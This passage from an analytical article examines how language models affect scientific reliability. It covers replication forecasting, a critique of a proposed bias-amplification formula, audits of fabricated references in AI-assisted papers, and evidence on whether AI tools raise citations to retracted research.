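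The test counts small changes as well as serious ones. For example, it treats a change from "coffee did not result in" extra heartbeats to "coffee does not increase" them as a broader claim. As this example shows, a model can overstate a null result too, so the test does not measure a preference for positive results. All ten models date from March 2025 or earlier, so the percentages may not apply to current ones.

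Overstated summaries matter for refuted findings because they omit details that might make a reader cautious. A reader who learns only that "self-control is a limited resource" has less reason to look for a larger experiment than one who learns that 67 people took part in the 1998 experiment.

### Can models predict which findings will replicate?

Language models might also help identify doubtful findings before anyone repeats the experiment. Saynova, Hansson and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models*, had four models play the participants in 14 behavioural studies, nine of which had replicated. If the simulated answers showed the original effect, the researchers took this as a sign that the finding was sound. They scored the models with F1, which combines the share of identifications that were correct with the share of cases found.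 Mistral 7B scored highest at 77%, and GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B both scored 67%.

Those scores are less impressive than they sound. Someone who called all 14 studies replicable would score 78% if the task is to identify the replicable ones. The models would look better if the task is to identify the failures, because calling all 14 failures would score only 53%. Either way, 14 studies are too few to rank the models.

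Simulated participants also tend to show effects too readily. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) describes research in which GPT-4 reproduced 73% to 81% of published main effects from psychology experiments. It often produced larger effects than people did, and significant results where the original studies had found none. GPT-4 may have been trained on some of the published results, in which case its agreement with them is not independent evidence.

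Another approach is to ask people or machines to forecast whether a finding will replicate. SCORE, a large project on the credibility of social and behavioural research, compared such forecasts with the results of actual replications. Jones (2026), who covered the project for *Nature*, wrote on her blog that people were right 76–78% of the time at best and computers "failed miserably", but that newer AI systems are doing far better. Andrew Tyner of the Center for Open Science, an author of the SCORE studies, was more reserved. He told the *New York Times* that AI predictions were "still not that impressive", though he thought there might be something in them (Zimmer, 2026).

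According to *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026), the average forecast of many language models can match or approach the accuracy of a crowd of human forecasters.

The Center for Open Science has also run a public competition for automated forecasts. Its *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 2 Results* reports that the entries separated successes from failures better than first-round entries did, but gave failed claims too high a chance of success. *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results* suggests one reason why forecasts can be too high. Teams in the third round had seen earlier outcomes, and may have expected a replication rate about ten percentage points above the real one. That round had only 41 claims, all on health behaviour, so it can't settle how well the forecasts work.

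In all these tests, the researchers gave the models a task about replication. A user who asks a chatbot how to improve self-control does not ask whether a finding will replicate, so a model that could predict this well may still present the finding as fact. For well-known replication failures like ego depletion, the model would not need to predict anything, because the replication results are already available.

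### The null result gap

In *Dead Science Walking*, Kargi Chauhan argues that automated research systems will make the literature's preference for positive results worse. Chauhan first defines a "null result gap", Δ, for the published findings in a field:

Δ = (share presented as positive) − (share that are true or replicate)

For psychology, Chauhan subtracts 0.36, the replication rate in the psychology project, from 0.92 to get Δ = 0.56. Chauhan gives no source for the 0.92, but it is plausible. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy's figures for the same project, 97% and 39%, give a similar gap of 0.58.

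The replication rate depends heavily on what counts as a successful replication. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), a SCORE study in *Nature*, applied 13 criteria to the same replications and got success rates from 28.6% to 74.8%, with a median of 49.3%. With Chauhan's 0.92, the gap could be from 0.17 to 0.63, or 0.43 at the median. A failed replication doesn't prove a finding false, so the gap may be smaller when measured by whether findings are true than by whether they replicate.

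Chauhan then multiplies three numbers, one for each stage of an automated system that searches the literature, writes up what it finds and scores the result:

*A* = 1.4 × 1.3 × 1.2 ≈ 2.18

Chauhan assigns retrieval a factor of 1.4, on the grounds that positive results are easier to find. Writing gets 1.3 because models turn mixed evidence into a confident account, and automated review gets 1.2 because it may reward fluent and novel claims. Multiplying the three, Chauhan concludes that such a system can amplify the distortion about 2.18 times.

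Nobody has measured these multipliers. Chauhan chose rough, cautious values, guided by studies of other things. The 1.4 is based partly on evidence that researchers are much less likely to publish null results. But that already helps explain why the literature looks so positive, so applying it to retrieval counts the same bias twice. Evidence that authors often leave negative findings out of their abstracts is more relevant, because many tools search abstracts. The 1.3 is based on Peters and Chin-Yee's results, which concern how broad a claim is, not whether it is positive. The 1.2 is based partly on GPT-4's tendency to choose whichever of two answers comes first, which would favour a null result listed first.

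The definition also requires every multiplier to be at least 1, so the formula cannot represent a system that corrects the literature, such as a search tool that would reduce the gap by reliably returning failed replications. Chauhan shows that smaller multipliers still give amplification (1.2 × 1.15 × 1.1 ≈ 1.52), but so would any multipliers above 1.

Multiplying the numbers treats the stages as independent. Chauhan acknowledges that they probably are not, and argues that the true amplification may be higher because a one-sided search makes confident writing and a good review more likely. Dependence could also lower the amplification, because if the search returns no null results, the model has no mixed evidence to oversimplify and the writing stage adds little.

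The gap, Δ, also has a maximum. If 36% of findings are true, Δ cannot exceed 0.64, even when a system presents every finding as positive. A gap of 0.56 can therefore grow by a factor of at most 1.14, far below 2.18. Chauhan elsewhere multiplies the gap itself by the three numbers and gets 1.22, which is impossible because a difference between two shares cannot exceed 1. Chauhan calls this an index, not a probability, but it is then unclear what a value of 1.22 would predict about a real system.

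The remaining qualitative argument is reasonable. A tool cannot retrieve null results that nobody published, and the biases Chauhan describes could accumulate. Testing this would mean giving systems collections of papers with a known share of null results and measuring how positive their reports are.

### Ego depletion with and without the replication

To illustrate the argument, Chauhan imagines someone asking an AI system in 2026 to propose ways of improving self-control. Suppose its search returns only papers from before the 2016 replication, including the 1998 experiment, many follow-up studies, and reviews that treat ego depletion as established. The system writes a plausible proposal based on the effect, and all its references are real papers that don't need a retraction label. An automated reviewer gives the proposal a high score for its citations and social relevance.

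If the search also returns the 2016 replication, the system can average it with the 1998 result, giving more weight to the more precise one. This reduces the estimated effect from 2.05 standard deviations to about 0.08, which leaves little reason to build a proposal on ego depletion.

Hardwicke and colleagues' counts give a rough idea of how easily a search could miss the replication. By the end of 2019, 1,974 articles had cited the 1998 study, and 136 of them (about 7%) also cited the replication. If a tool picked ten of the 1,974 at random, there would be a 49% chance that none cited the replication. The chance would fall to around 11% if it picked ten from 2017 to 2019, when about a fifth of the articles cited it. Favouring recent papers would therefore help, but favouring highly cited papers could make a miss more likely, because older papers have had longer to collect citations.

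A failed replication is easier to find than a retraction notice because it is a full paper on the same subject. The 2016 replication has "ego-depletion effect" in its title, so a search for the effect by name would probably return it, but a search for "ways to improve self-control" might not.

Even a tool that found both papers could not simply label the 1998 study wrong, because the 2016 laboratories used a different task and defenders of ego depletion argue that such differences matter. In 2021, Hardwicke and colleagues described the debate as far from settled. A careful answer would give the size and result of both studies and mention the dispute over the method.

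## What do audits find in the reference lists of AI-assisted papers?

Most audits of AI-assisted papers count fabricated references, not citations to retracted papers. Fabricated references are easier to trace to language models, because authors who don't use one seldom list a paper that doesn't exist but have always cited retracted work. The counts are therefore only indirect evidence about discredited findings. An author who cites a nonexistent paper cannot have read it, and may not have checked whether the real papers on the list had been retracted.

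### Unmatched references since ChatGPT

The largest of these audits, *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), covers 111 million references in about 2.5 million papers. The papers came from three preprint servers, where authors post manuscripts before peer review, and from PubMed Central (PMC), an archive of full-text biomedical articles. The researchers estimate that papers in these four collections added 146,932 fabricated references in 2025.

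They did not reach this total by identifying fabricated references one by one. Zhao, Wang and colleagues, in *Supplementary Information for LLM hallucinations in the wild*, describe a calculation with five main steps:

1. Search for each reference's title in an index built from Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, allowing for small differences in wording. This matched 95.1% of references. The researchers left out references that gave no title, which made up 18.2% of the data.
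2. Use a language model, GPT-4o mini, to remove references to news articles, reports and other non-academic sources, and to correct titles that the software had misread. After another search, 1.54% of references remained unmatched.
3. Search for the remaining titles in Google Scholar, and keep only those that still can't be verified.
4. Compare the unmatched share in each later month with the share in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, while holding constant the mix of journals that authors cited. The difference is the excess.
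5. Multiply the excess by the number of references in that month.

For arXiv, a server used mainly in physics, mathematics and computer science, the excess in August 2025 was 0.39%. The estimated count was 3,353, which implies about 860,000 references that month. The other collections had these results:

| Collection | References examined | Excess in August 2025 | Estimated fabricated references that month |
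|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 44.1 million | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv (biology) | 21.2 million | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN (social sciences and law) | 26.8 million | 1.91% | 767 |
| PMC (10% sample of papers) | 19.2 million | 0.27% | 8,140 |

The data end in August 2025, so part of the 146,932 total for the year is a projection. Zhao and colleagues fitted an exponential growth curve to the monthly counts and extended it to December. Nearly two-thirds of the August total comes from PMC, where the count appears to be scaled up from the 10% sample.

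Epidemiologists use a similar method to estimate deaths from a heatwave. They compare the number of deaths with the number expected in a normal summer, which gives a total without showing who died of the heat. Some references failed to match before ChatGPT too, for instance because software misread the title or the databases didn't cover the journal. Such failures continue, and the data don't distinguish them from fabrications.

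Zhao and colleagues put a probability on this. If *u* is the unmatched rate before ChatGPT and *ε* is the excess, the chance that a given unmatched reference is fabricated is

*p* = *ε* / (*ε* + *u*)

Suppose that 0.4% of references failed to match in 2022 and 0.8% fail now. Then *ε* and *u* are both 0.4%, and *p* is one half. An editor who accused every author with an unmatched reference would be wrong for half of those references, even though the estimate of the total could be accurate.

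The estimate depends on ordinary matching failures staying at their 2022 rate. If authors have started citing more work that the databases miss, the excess unmatched references will include some genuine papers. Holding the mix of cited journals constant removes part of this problem. The estimate probably also misses some fabricated references, because the matching rules are lenient enough to accept a fabricated title that closely resembles a real one. Zhao and colleagues consider their figure a lower bound.

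Google Scholar is also an imperfect check, because it can create an entry for a work found only in another paper's reference list, even if that reference is fabricated. The researchers therefore accepted such an entry only if it had at least three citations or if at least three records contained the title. The number of these entries for nonexistent publications has grown since 2024.

### The link with AI writing

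To test whether language models were behind the rise, Zhao and colleagues ran the AI-text detector Pangram on 127,182 arXiv abstracts. Subfields with more signs of AI writing had higher rates of fabricated references. The correlation was 0.44, so AI writing accounts for about a fifth of the variation between subfields. The same pattern held for individual papers. The detector examined only abstracts, so the test can't show how any author found their references.

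The timing of the rise in fabricated references is consistent with language models being the cause, but it does not match the first surge in AI-assisted writing. That surge began in early 2023, while fabricated references rose fastest from the middle of 2024. Zhao and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the delay reflects the later arrival of chatbots that search the web and compile references.

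Most affected papers contain only a few unmatched references. In PMC, the share of papers with up to a tenth of their references unmatched grew by 1.43 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched grew by 0.018 points. This suggests that many authors accept a few of a model's suggestions without checking them, and that wholly fake papers account for little of the rise.

Less experienced authors were more likely to cite papers that don't exist. The last author on a paper is often the senior member of the team. On arXiv, last authors on papers with fabricated references had published 62% fewer papers before 2023 than last authors in a comparison group. In PMC, they had published 27% fewer. Fabricated references were also more common in papers with one author or a small team, perhaps because fewer people read the reference list.

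### What happens between preprint and journal

Peer review removes few fabricated references from the papers that journals accept. Zhao and colleagues took 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references, compared them with their published versions in PMC, and estimated that 85.3% of the fabricated references remained.

The 85.3% figure covers only papers that were published. Of the 9,245 bioRxiv preprints with an unmatched reference, 3,992 had been published elsewhere by December 2025. Many of the others were probably too recent to have been published, but journals may have rejected some, possibly in part because of poor reference lists. The result is strong evidence that editors and reviewers seldom correct these references in papers they accept, but weaker evidence about how many they keep out by rejecting papers.

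Rejection may keep many problematic citations out of published papers. *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, a *Nature* feature (Naddaf and Quill, 2026), reports an observation by Joe Shockman, who runs Grounded AI, which sells reference-checking software. He said his tool flags about ten times as many problematic citations in manuscripts submitted to publishers as in published papers. Shockman has a commercial interest in the subject, but his observation is compatible with the 85.3%, because a journal can reject many bad manuscripts and still fail to correct the ones it accepts.

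Among 30,981 submissions that the preprint server arXiv rejected, the rate of fabricated references reached 2.2% by August 2025, 4.5 times the rate in accepted papers. Moderators do not systematically check reference lists, so they probably rejected these submissions for other faults. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of the nonexistent references submitted to arXiv still appeared on the site.

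### Counting papers instead of references

The audit led by Maxim Topaz measured the share of papers with at least one fabricated reference, rather than the share of references that were fabricated. It examined 2.5 million papers in PMC's open-access collection, published between January 2023 and 18 February 2026. Among 97.1 million references, it found 4,046 fabricated ones in 2,810 papers, according to Eye on Optics' *Fake citations abound in medical literature* (2026). Its headline rate, one in 277 papers in the first seven weeks of 2026, was up from one in 2,828 in 2023 and one in 458 in 2025, according to Retraction Watch.

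Counting affected papers gives a paper with one fabricated reference the same weight as a paper with many. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (Topaz, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) mentions an extreme case from the audit, a paper on urinary-diversion surgery in which 18 of the 30 references were fabricated. The share of affected papers can also rise simply because reference lists get longer.

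The two audits can be compared by converting Topaz's figure from a rate per paper to a rate per reference. The papers in his audit had about 39 references each, and the affected ones averaged 1.4 fabricated references. His 2025 rate of one affected paper in 458 is therefore about one fabricated reference in 12,000. Zhao and colleagues' estimate for PMC in August 2025 is one in 370, more than thirty times as high. The conversion is rough because it uses averages for the whole period, but the gap is too large to come from rounding.

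Most of the gap probably comes from differences in what each audit could detect. Topaz's team counted only references with a PubMed identifier, so an invented reference without one would not have counted. Many of the fabrications it found paired an invented title with the identifier of an unrelated paper. Practical Neurology reports that the team estimated how many of its flagged references were truly fabricated, but not how many fabrications it had missed, so its total is best read as a minimum. Zhao and colleagues' method can detect any invented title, but it could also count genuine works that have become harder to match.

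Neither audit can establish what caused the fabricated citations. Topaz's letter in *The Lancet*, quoted in beSpacific's blog post *Fabricated citations*, lists paper mills, deliberate misconduct and careless use of AI as possible causes. The sharp rise suggests AI use, but paper mills may also use language models, so these causes overlap.

### Audits with manual checks

In an audit for Naddaf and Quill's feature, journalists and the company Grounded AI analysed more than 4,000 publications from 2025, with equal numbers from five large publishers. Grounded AI's software ranked the publications by risk, and the journalists checked the suspicious references in the top 100 by hand. Sixty-five publications contained at least one reference to a work that did not seem to exist. In 22, the flagged references were genuine, and 13 cases remained unclear.

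If the same rate (about 1.6%) held for all of the roughly 7 million scholarly publications from 2025, more than 110,000 would contain an invalid reference. Two limits of the audit suggest that 1.6% is too low for the literature as a whole. The sample came from five large companies, which have more staff and software for checking references than small publishers do, and the journalists checked only 100 publications, although the software had found some risk in a few hundred more. But the audit had no comparison from before 2023, so some of the invalid references may be ordinary human mistakes.

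Grounded AI's software also flags citations to retracted papers, but the feature gives no count of these.

Computer-science conferences show a similar rise. Naddaf and Quill report on an analysis of nearly 18,000 papers accepted by three conferences. In 2025, 2.6% of the papers had at least one potentially fabricated reference, compared with about 0.3% in 2024. Another analysis put the share at 2–6% for four other conferences in 2025, but it included references with reworded titles.

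Figures for submissions can be much higher. Alison Johnston, who edits a journal of political economy, told *Nature* that she rejected a quarter of about 100 submissions in January 2026 over fake references. The publisher Frontiers said its checks flag possible reference problems in about 5% of manuscripts, though some of those flags are false alarms. These figures cover manuscripts submitted to journals, so they can't be compared with rates in published papers.

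Individual references can also be hard to classify. Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist at the University of Toulouse who studies fabricated papers, received an alert that a dental journal had cited him. The cited title resembled that of a preprint he had posted in 2021, but the reference listed the journal as *Nature* and its DOI did not lead to the preprint. One of the paper's authors said that ChatGPT had suggested the reference, which he called "a corrupted citation", and the journal corrected it. Auditors could count this reference as a fabrication or match it to Cabanac's preprint, depending on how strict their criteria are.

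Language models are unreliable at judging whether a recent paper exists, at least when they rely on memory. *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for citation-checking tools, found that several models wrongly flagged at least 59% of genuine recent references. Most of these models had finished training before the papers came out. Two newer models from Anthropic, trained on later data, did not have this problem. An audit that relied on such a checker could show a steep rise in fabricated references even if authors had fabricated none. The audits by Zhao and Topaz are less vulnerable to this error because they checked titles against databases, although both also used AI for part of the work.

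### A preference for prominent authors

The genuine references in these papers are more informative about discredited findings than the fabricated ones. If an author took one invented reference from a model, some of the real ones probably came from it too. Zhao and colleagues therefore compared the valid references in papers that also contained fabricated ones with the references in other papers from the same month and subfield that had reference lists of the same length. The valid references found alongside fabricated ones were more often to work by authors who had published more and been cited more.

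The fabricated references were 22.2% less likely than real ones to name an author with any publication record. But the real researchers they did name had published 68.8% more papers and received 58.3% more citations than authors named in comparable genuine references. Models often build invented references from real parts, such as a well-known researcher, her usual co-authors and a journal in her field.

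Zhao and colleagues call their result on valid references "suggestive". Inexperience could also explain it, because researchers who cite nonexistent papers tend to be less experienced, and the comparison papers were not matched on experience. Newcomers to a field may cite its famous names whether or not they use a language model.

Tests of the models themselves support the idea that they prefer highly cited work. Algaba and colleagues found this preference when they asked models to suggest references. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, examined the related question of whether models describe well-known papers more accurately. They gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash the titles and first authors of 931 papers and asked for a complete reference in BibTeX, a standard format for bibliographies. All three models could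 search the web.

The models got 83.6% of the individual details right, but only 50.9% of the references were entirely correct. Accuracy was 27.7 percentage points lower for recent papers than for popular ones, most of which had hundreds or thousands of citations. Rao and Callison-Burch conclude that the models rely heavily on memory even when they can search. Part of the gap may instead exist because search engines had probably not yet indexed some of the newest papers.

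This test measured how well models describe a paper that the user has already chosen, so it doesn't show which papers the models would pick. It does suggest another way for AI tools to favour famous work. If an author checks a model's suggestions and deletes those with wrong details, famous papers are more likely to stay in the reference list, because the model gets their details right more often.

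A tool that favors highly cited papers might recommend discredited work more often than a random choice would, which could help some discredited findings spread. Mohasel Arjomandi found that retracted papers tend to be cited more than comparable papers before their retraction, and Serra-Garcia and Gneezy found a similar but less certain pattern for studies that failed to replicate.

A model's preference for famous papers could also reduce citations to retracted work. Such a model will seldom suggest an obscure retracted trial, the kind that authors are most likely to cite without mentioning the retraction. Zhao and colleagues counted citations to prominent people, who publish both sound and unsound papers, so the data don't show whether AI-assisted papers cite more retracted work or less.

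### AI-associated words in retracted papers

Papers that journals later retract are more likely than others to contain words typical of AI writing. Kousha and Thelwall searched titles and abstracts in Scopus for 12 such words. For 2024, at least one of the words appeared in 15.8% of retracted papers (262 of 1,657) and in 8.1% of other papers (245,741 of about 3 million). The share among retracted papers had risen since ChatGPT's release.

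About one in 940 papers with an AI-associated word had been retracted, roughly double the rate of one in 2,000 among papers without such a word. But more than 99.8% of the papers with these words had not been retracted, so an editor could not use the words to identify bad papers.

Several things besides AI could produce this difference. Paper mills may use language models to write quickly, in which case fraud would explain both the wording and the retractions. Both retractions and the 12 words are also more common in some fields and publishers than in others. Researchers who are not native English speakers may use AI more for translation and editing, which Kousha and Thelwall consider entirely legitimate. They describe the difference as a reason to form hypotheses, not as evidence that AI use leads to retraction.

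The 2024 figures also cover only papers that journals retracted quickly. A paper with obvious faults, such as a chatbot's reply left in the text, may attract complaints within weeks, while invented data can take years to uncover. The difference could shrink as journals retract more papers from 2024.

Even if AI-assisted papers turn out to be less reliable, they do not necessarily cite unreliable work, since a badly written paper from a mill can have a flawless bibliography. Careful papers can also cite retracted trials. Kousha and Thelwall looked at the wording of retracted papers, not their references. To find out whether AI tools have increased citations to retracted work, researchers have to count those citations directly.

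### Better models, older papers

The newest models invent far fewer references than the early ones did. In 2023, William Walters and Esther Wilder asked ChatGPT, which then ran GPT-3.5, to write short literature reviews and found that 55% of the works it cited were fake. In a 2026 case study, Queen and Zou sent the same prompts to GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 and found that they rarely fabricated a citation, with a rate at or close to zero for the best current models.

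Results were much worse in a harder test, in which Topaz and colleagues removed one reference from each of 69 passages from biomedical papers and asked 26 models to supply it. The models came out between March 2023 and May 2026, and none could search the web. Of 24,518 responses, 55.4% named a paper that the researchers could not find in any of four indexes. Among the five models released in 2026, the figure was 35.3%.

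Fabrication rates varied widely between models. Ministral 3B, a very small model, fabricated 98.4% of its responses. Claude Opus 4.8 fabricated only 10.2%, partly because it declined to answer about half the time. When it did answer, it fabricated 21.3% of its references. For every company with several model sizes in the test, the smallest model supplied the fewest real references.

The two studies' results may differ largely because the tasks differed. A model writing a literature review can choose papers it recalls well, while a model filling a gap in someone else's text has to find a paper that fits and may invent one if it can't. In 50 of the 69 passages, the missing reference was itself fabricated in the published paper, so a suitable real paper may not always have existed. Queen and Zou also tested newer models, released up to September 2026.

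Models can also make errors when citing real papers. In Topaz and colleagues' test, 30.9% of the responses named a real paper and gave an identifier that led to it. These references almost always had the right journal, but only about half had the right list of authors. In the rest, the model typically gave the correct first author and invented the others. An audit that checks only for nonexistent titles would miss these errors, so the number of fabrications could fall while many reference lists remained inaccurate.

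Published papers are likely to improve later than the tools do. If a paper published in the first seven weeks of 2026 took the median 224 days that Hsiao and Schneider quote for medical journals, it was submitted between late May and early July 2025. Its authors probably compiled the references even earlier, with the models available in 2024 or early 2025. Topaz's figure of one paper in 277 therefore reflects tools that were already out of date when his audit appeared in May 2026.

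Research about language models has the same delay. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) describes a study that a journal published three days after accepting it. The newest model in that study was already about 287 days old.

Many authors also don't use the best model available. Free and cheap products often run smaller models, and Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* concludes that such models are probably not getting better at avoiding fabricated citations in legal work. That may not hold for science, but small models also did poorly in Topaz and colleagues' test. Growing use can also offset improvements in the models. If a tool invents half as many references per request but authors make three times as many requests, invented references rise by half.

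An improvement should appear first in preprints, which skip the wait for peer review, and several months later in journals. Zhao and colleagues' data end in August 2025 and Topaz's audit data end in February 2026, so neither dataset can show the effect of models released after its end date.

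## Have AI tools increased citations to retracted work?

No published study appears to have compared how often AI-assisted papers and other papers cite retracted work. The evidence is indirect and consists of yearly citation counts, checks of recent reference lists, and research on how authors' habits change when they start using language models. Post-retraction citations have become more common since ChatGPT came out, but the number of retractions jumped in the same period, and the existing data can't separate the effect of AI tools from the effect of more retractions.

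### The count for 2024

Thornhill found 50,629 citations in 2024 to papers that journals had already retracted. There were about 182,000 such citations from 2000 to 2022, an average of some 8,000 a year. Even given the upward trend over that period, the count was high in 2024, the second full year in which researchers could use ChatGPT.

It was also the year after a record wave of retractions. According to Mohasel Arjomandi, 13,210 papers received their first retraction notice in 2023, more than in any earlier year. Retractions linked to paper mills rose from 246 in 2020 to 6,782 in 2023. Thornhill counted the 2024 citations under several rules for what comes "after" a retraction, and the differences between those counts show when journals had retracted the cited papers:

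| Year of the retraction | Citations in 2024 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 or earlier | 20,479 | 40% |
| 2023 | 21,888 | 43% |
| 2024, before the citing paper came out | 8,262 | 16% |

Hindawi papers received 51% of the 2024 citations to papers retracted in 2023 or 2024. That is roughly 15,000 citations, or three in ten of all citations to retracted papers that year. Hindawi had by far the highest retraction rate in Oppenlaender's comparison.

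Many of the citing authors had no chance to take the retraction into account. About half of the 2024 citations came within a year of the retraction, compared with 36% across all years. Someone who submitted a manuscript in spring 2023 could not have known that one of the references would be retracted that autumn. The retractions of 2023 would have led to many post-retraction citations in 2024 even if nobody had ever used a chatbot.

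Changes in the citation index affect counts for recent years most. Citing papers from 2023 onwards account for almost nine-tenths of the increase Thornhill found over a year of OpenCitations releases, while the count for 2000 to 2022 rose by only 3.7%. His first figure for 2024, from the March 2026 release, was 44,046, and the July release raised it by about 15%. Some of that rise may be due to a technical fault, since the files of one release contained 4.4% fewer citations than stated.

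The list of retractions also has gaps, which have the opposite effect. Mohasel Arjomandi found 3,205 papers that PubMed flags as retracted but that were missing from his copy of the Retraction Watch Database. Three-quarters of them had retraction notices from 2024 or later, so counts for the most recent years are probably too low.

Changes of this size could easily hide an effect of AI. Gray estimated that a little over 10% of papers from 2024 were AI-assisted. If those papers cited retracted work twice as often as others, the yearly count would rise by about 10%, less than it rose between two releases of the index. Holzwarth and colleagues estimated 52% for biomedical papers that year, and the same doubling would then raise the count by about half. That increase would normally be harder to miss, but 2024 was an unusual year.

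### Growth before and after ChatGPT

Longer records give little sign of a turning point. Cabanac and Weber-Boer, in *Postretraction References in Biomedical and Clinical Sciences*, searched 12.2 million articles from 2005 to 2024 for references to work that a publisher had already retracted, withdrawn or removed:

| | 2005 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Articles published | 368,338 | 983,837 |
| Articles citing retracted work | 674 (0.18%) | 13,927 (1.4%) |
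| All references | 8.5 million | 33.1 million |
| References to retracted work | 688 (0.008%) | 15,339 (0.046%) |

The 1.4% comes from dividing their counts. Their abstract gives 1.69%, which does not match the numbers printed beside it.

The share of articles that cite retracted work grew nearly eightfold, partly because reference lists grew from about 23 references per article to about 34, while retracted work's share of all references grew less than sixfold. There were also far more retracted papers to cite in 2024 than in 2005.

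Cabanac and Weber-Boer report that the number of different retracted papers cited in a year doubled between 2019 and 2024, to 14,214. It had already grown about elevenfold between 2005, when it was 638, and 2019. Average growth was roughly 19% a year up to 2019 and 15% a year afterwards. These averages don't suggest that chatbots sped up the growth, but they don't rule it out. The number could have been flat until 2022 and then jumped, though the 2023 retractions could have caused such a jump.

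There is some evidence on papers from 2025, when more authors were using AI tools. Manusights' *How often do recent papers cite retracted research?* (2026) checked 12,402 papers from 54 biomedical journals against retraction records. Their 744,770 references included 162 citations to retracted papers and 25 to papers with an expression of concern. Of the papers checked, 1.4% contained at least one such citation.

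This figure matches the 1.4% for 2024 by coincidence. Manusights recorded the status of each reference in June 2026, so its figure includes papers that journals retracted after the citing paper came out. The sample covers only selected journals, many of them prestigious, and leaves out papers with fewer than ten references that Manusights could look up. The company offers a reference-checking tool and so has an interest in the subject. It first called the rate a lower bound for the field, then corrected that reading in September 2026. The study has no matching sample from before ChatGPT and did not record which papers were AI-assisted.

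### How AI tools could increase these citations

An author who accepts a chatbot's suggestions may cite a retracted paper because the chatbot did not mention the retraction, an omission that was common in Labenbacher and colleagues' test. Products differ a great deal. When Yao and colleagues tested chatbots on 93 retracted stem-cell papers (*AI misuse of retracted literature*, 2025), ChatGPT based 74 answers on retracted papers, Grok 53 and DeepSeek one. ChatGPT was also the best at identifying the paper behind the question. A tool that is good at finding papers may therefore supply more retracted ones, unless it also checks their status.

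Neither test compared authors using the tools with the same authors searching PubMed or Google Scholar for the same topic, so the tests don't show whether authors cite more retracted work when they use the tools.

AI tools may also lead authors to read fewer of the papers they cite. Fabricated references show that some authors don't open everything they cite, but nobody has measured whether this has become more common since chatbots arrived.

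A chatbot can also give false reassurance. An author who pastes in a reference list, as in Metze's test, and trusts the answer may not check a proper database. According to Retraction Watch, Serge Horbach, who studies research practices at Radboud University in the Netherlands, took Metze's results as a warning not to use language models this way.

Another possibility is that authors who use AI publish more. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2026), followed 168,553 authors on arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN from January 2022 to July 2024 and found that authors' output rose after they began using language models. Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet have criticised the result, and *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity* (2026) defends it. The dispute is about selection. If an author counts as a user from the first abstract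 that looks AI-assisted, prolific authors have more chances to be counted, and the starting date always falls in a month when the author posted a paper.

*AI-Assisted Writing Is Growing Fastest Among Less Established Scientists in Non-English-Speaking Countries* (2025) also reports that authors whose share of AI-generated text grew by ten percentage points more than others' gained roughly 0.25 to 0.35 more publications. This is a correlation, and busy authors may be more inclined to use AI.

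Higher output would raise the number of citations to retracted papers even if no single paper got worse. If every author wrote 10% more papers with the same citation habits, such citations would also rise by about 10%, while the share of papers containing one would stay the same. A study that counts citations could therefore reach a different conclusion about AI than one that measures the share of papers. In *Dead Science Walking*, Chauhan raises a separate concern about volume, that automated systems could produce claims faster than replications and retractions can correct them.

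Citation counts also miss people who read a retracted paper but never cite it. ChatGPT recommended a retracted soy-label paper by Brian Wansink to McIntosh and Agrawal. The paper has 94 citations, 19 of them from after the retraction, but McIntosh and Agrawal point out that a chatbot's recommendation adds readers who will never appear in such a count. AI tools could spread a retracted finding widely among students, patients and journalists without changing the citation record.

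### How they could reduce them

AI tools could also help authors avoid retracted papers. A model connected to the web can look up a paper's current status, which an author working from a folder of old PDFs may never do. But the tests of 2025 products suggest that such models often did not check.

Authors can now check their reference lists automatically with the free Manusights checker, including from inside Claude and ChatGPT. Its availability doesn't show that many authors use it, and journals may not run the checks that other authors skip. Enago's *Why Retractions Don’t Reach the Papers That Cite Them*, a blog post from a company that sells services to authors, claims that journals recheck the formatting of reference lists at revision but never check whether the cited work still stands. "Never" is probably too strong, but Zhao and colleagues' finding that most fabricated references survive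 peer review suggests that thorough checks are uncommon.

The third argument is that authors who search with AI may copy fewer references from old bibliographies. Some evidence supports this. Kusumegi and colleagues found that after authors adopted language models, the median age of their references fell by 0.38 years and they cited 11.9% more books. Their references were also 4.3% less highly cited on arXiv, but the difference was under 1% on bioRxiv and not statistically significant on SSRN.

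Citing newer papers should mean fewer post-retraction citations, because journals take time to retract. For biomedical papers retracted after January 2024, the median time from publication to retraction was about 2.7 years, according to Mohasel Arjomandi. A one-year-old paper is unlikely to have a retraction notice yet, although it may receive one later. But the age of references shifted by only four or five months, and by under three months in biology, so any benefit is probably small.

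Zhao and colleagues, by contrast, found that genuine references appearing alongside fabricated ones were more often to prominent authors. The two results are compatible because the studies covered different groups. Zhao's comparison covers papers whose authors had accepted at least one invented reference, while Kusumegi and colleagues studied everyone whose writing showed signs of AI, including authors who used it only to polish their English.

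The arguments for an increase have somewhat better support so far, because researchers have seen tools supply retracted papers without a warning. The arguments for a decrease mostly describe what the tools can do. Neither set of arguments includes a measurement of what authors went on to cite.

### A study that would answer the question

Most of the data for a direct comparison exist, and Mohasel Arjomandi has already run a similar one, testing whether papers funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) cite retracted work less often than others. Of 2.3 million NIH-funded papers, 0.47% cited a paper retracted in an earlier year, compared with 0.48% of other biomedical papers. Among papers from the same journal and year, there was practically no difference (odds ratio 1.03, confidence interval 1.00 to 1.05). A study of AI would compare papers by AI use instead of funding, but it would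 need more careful matching.

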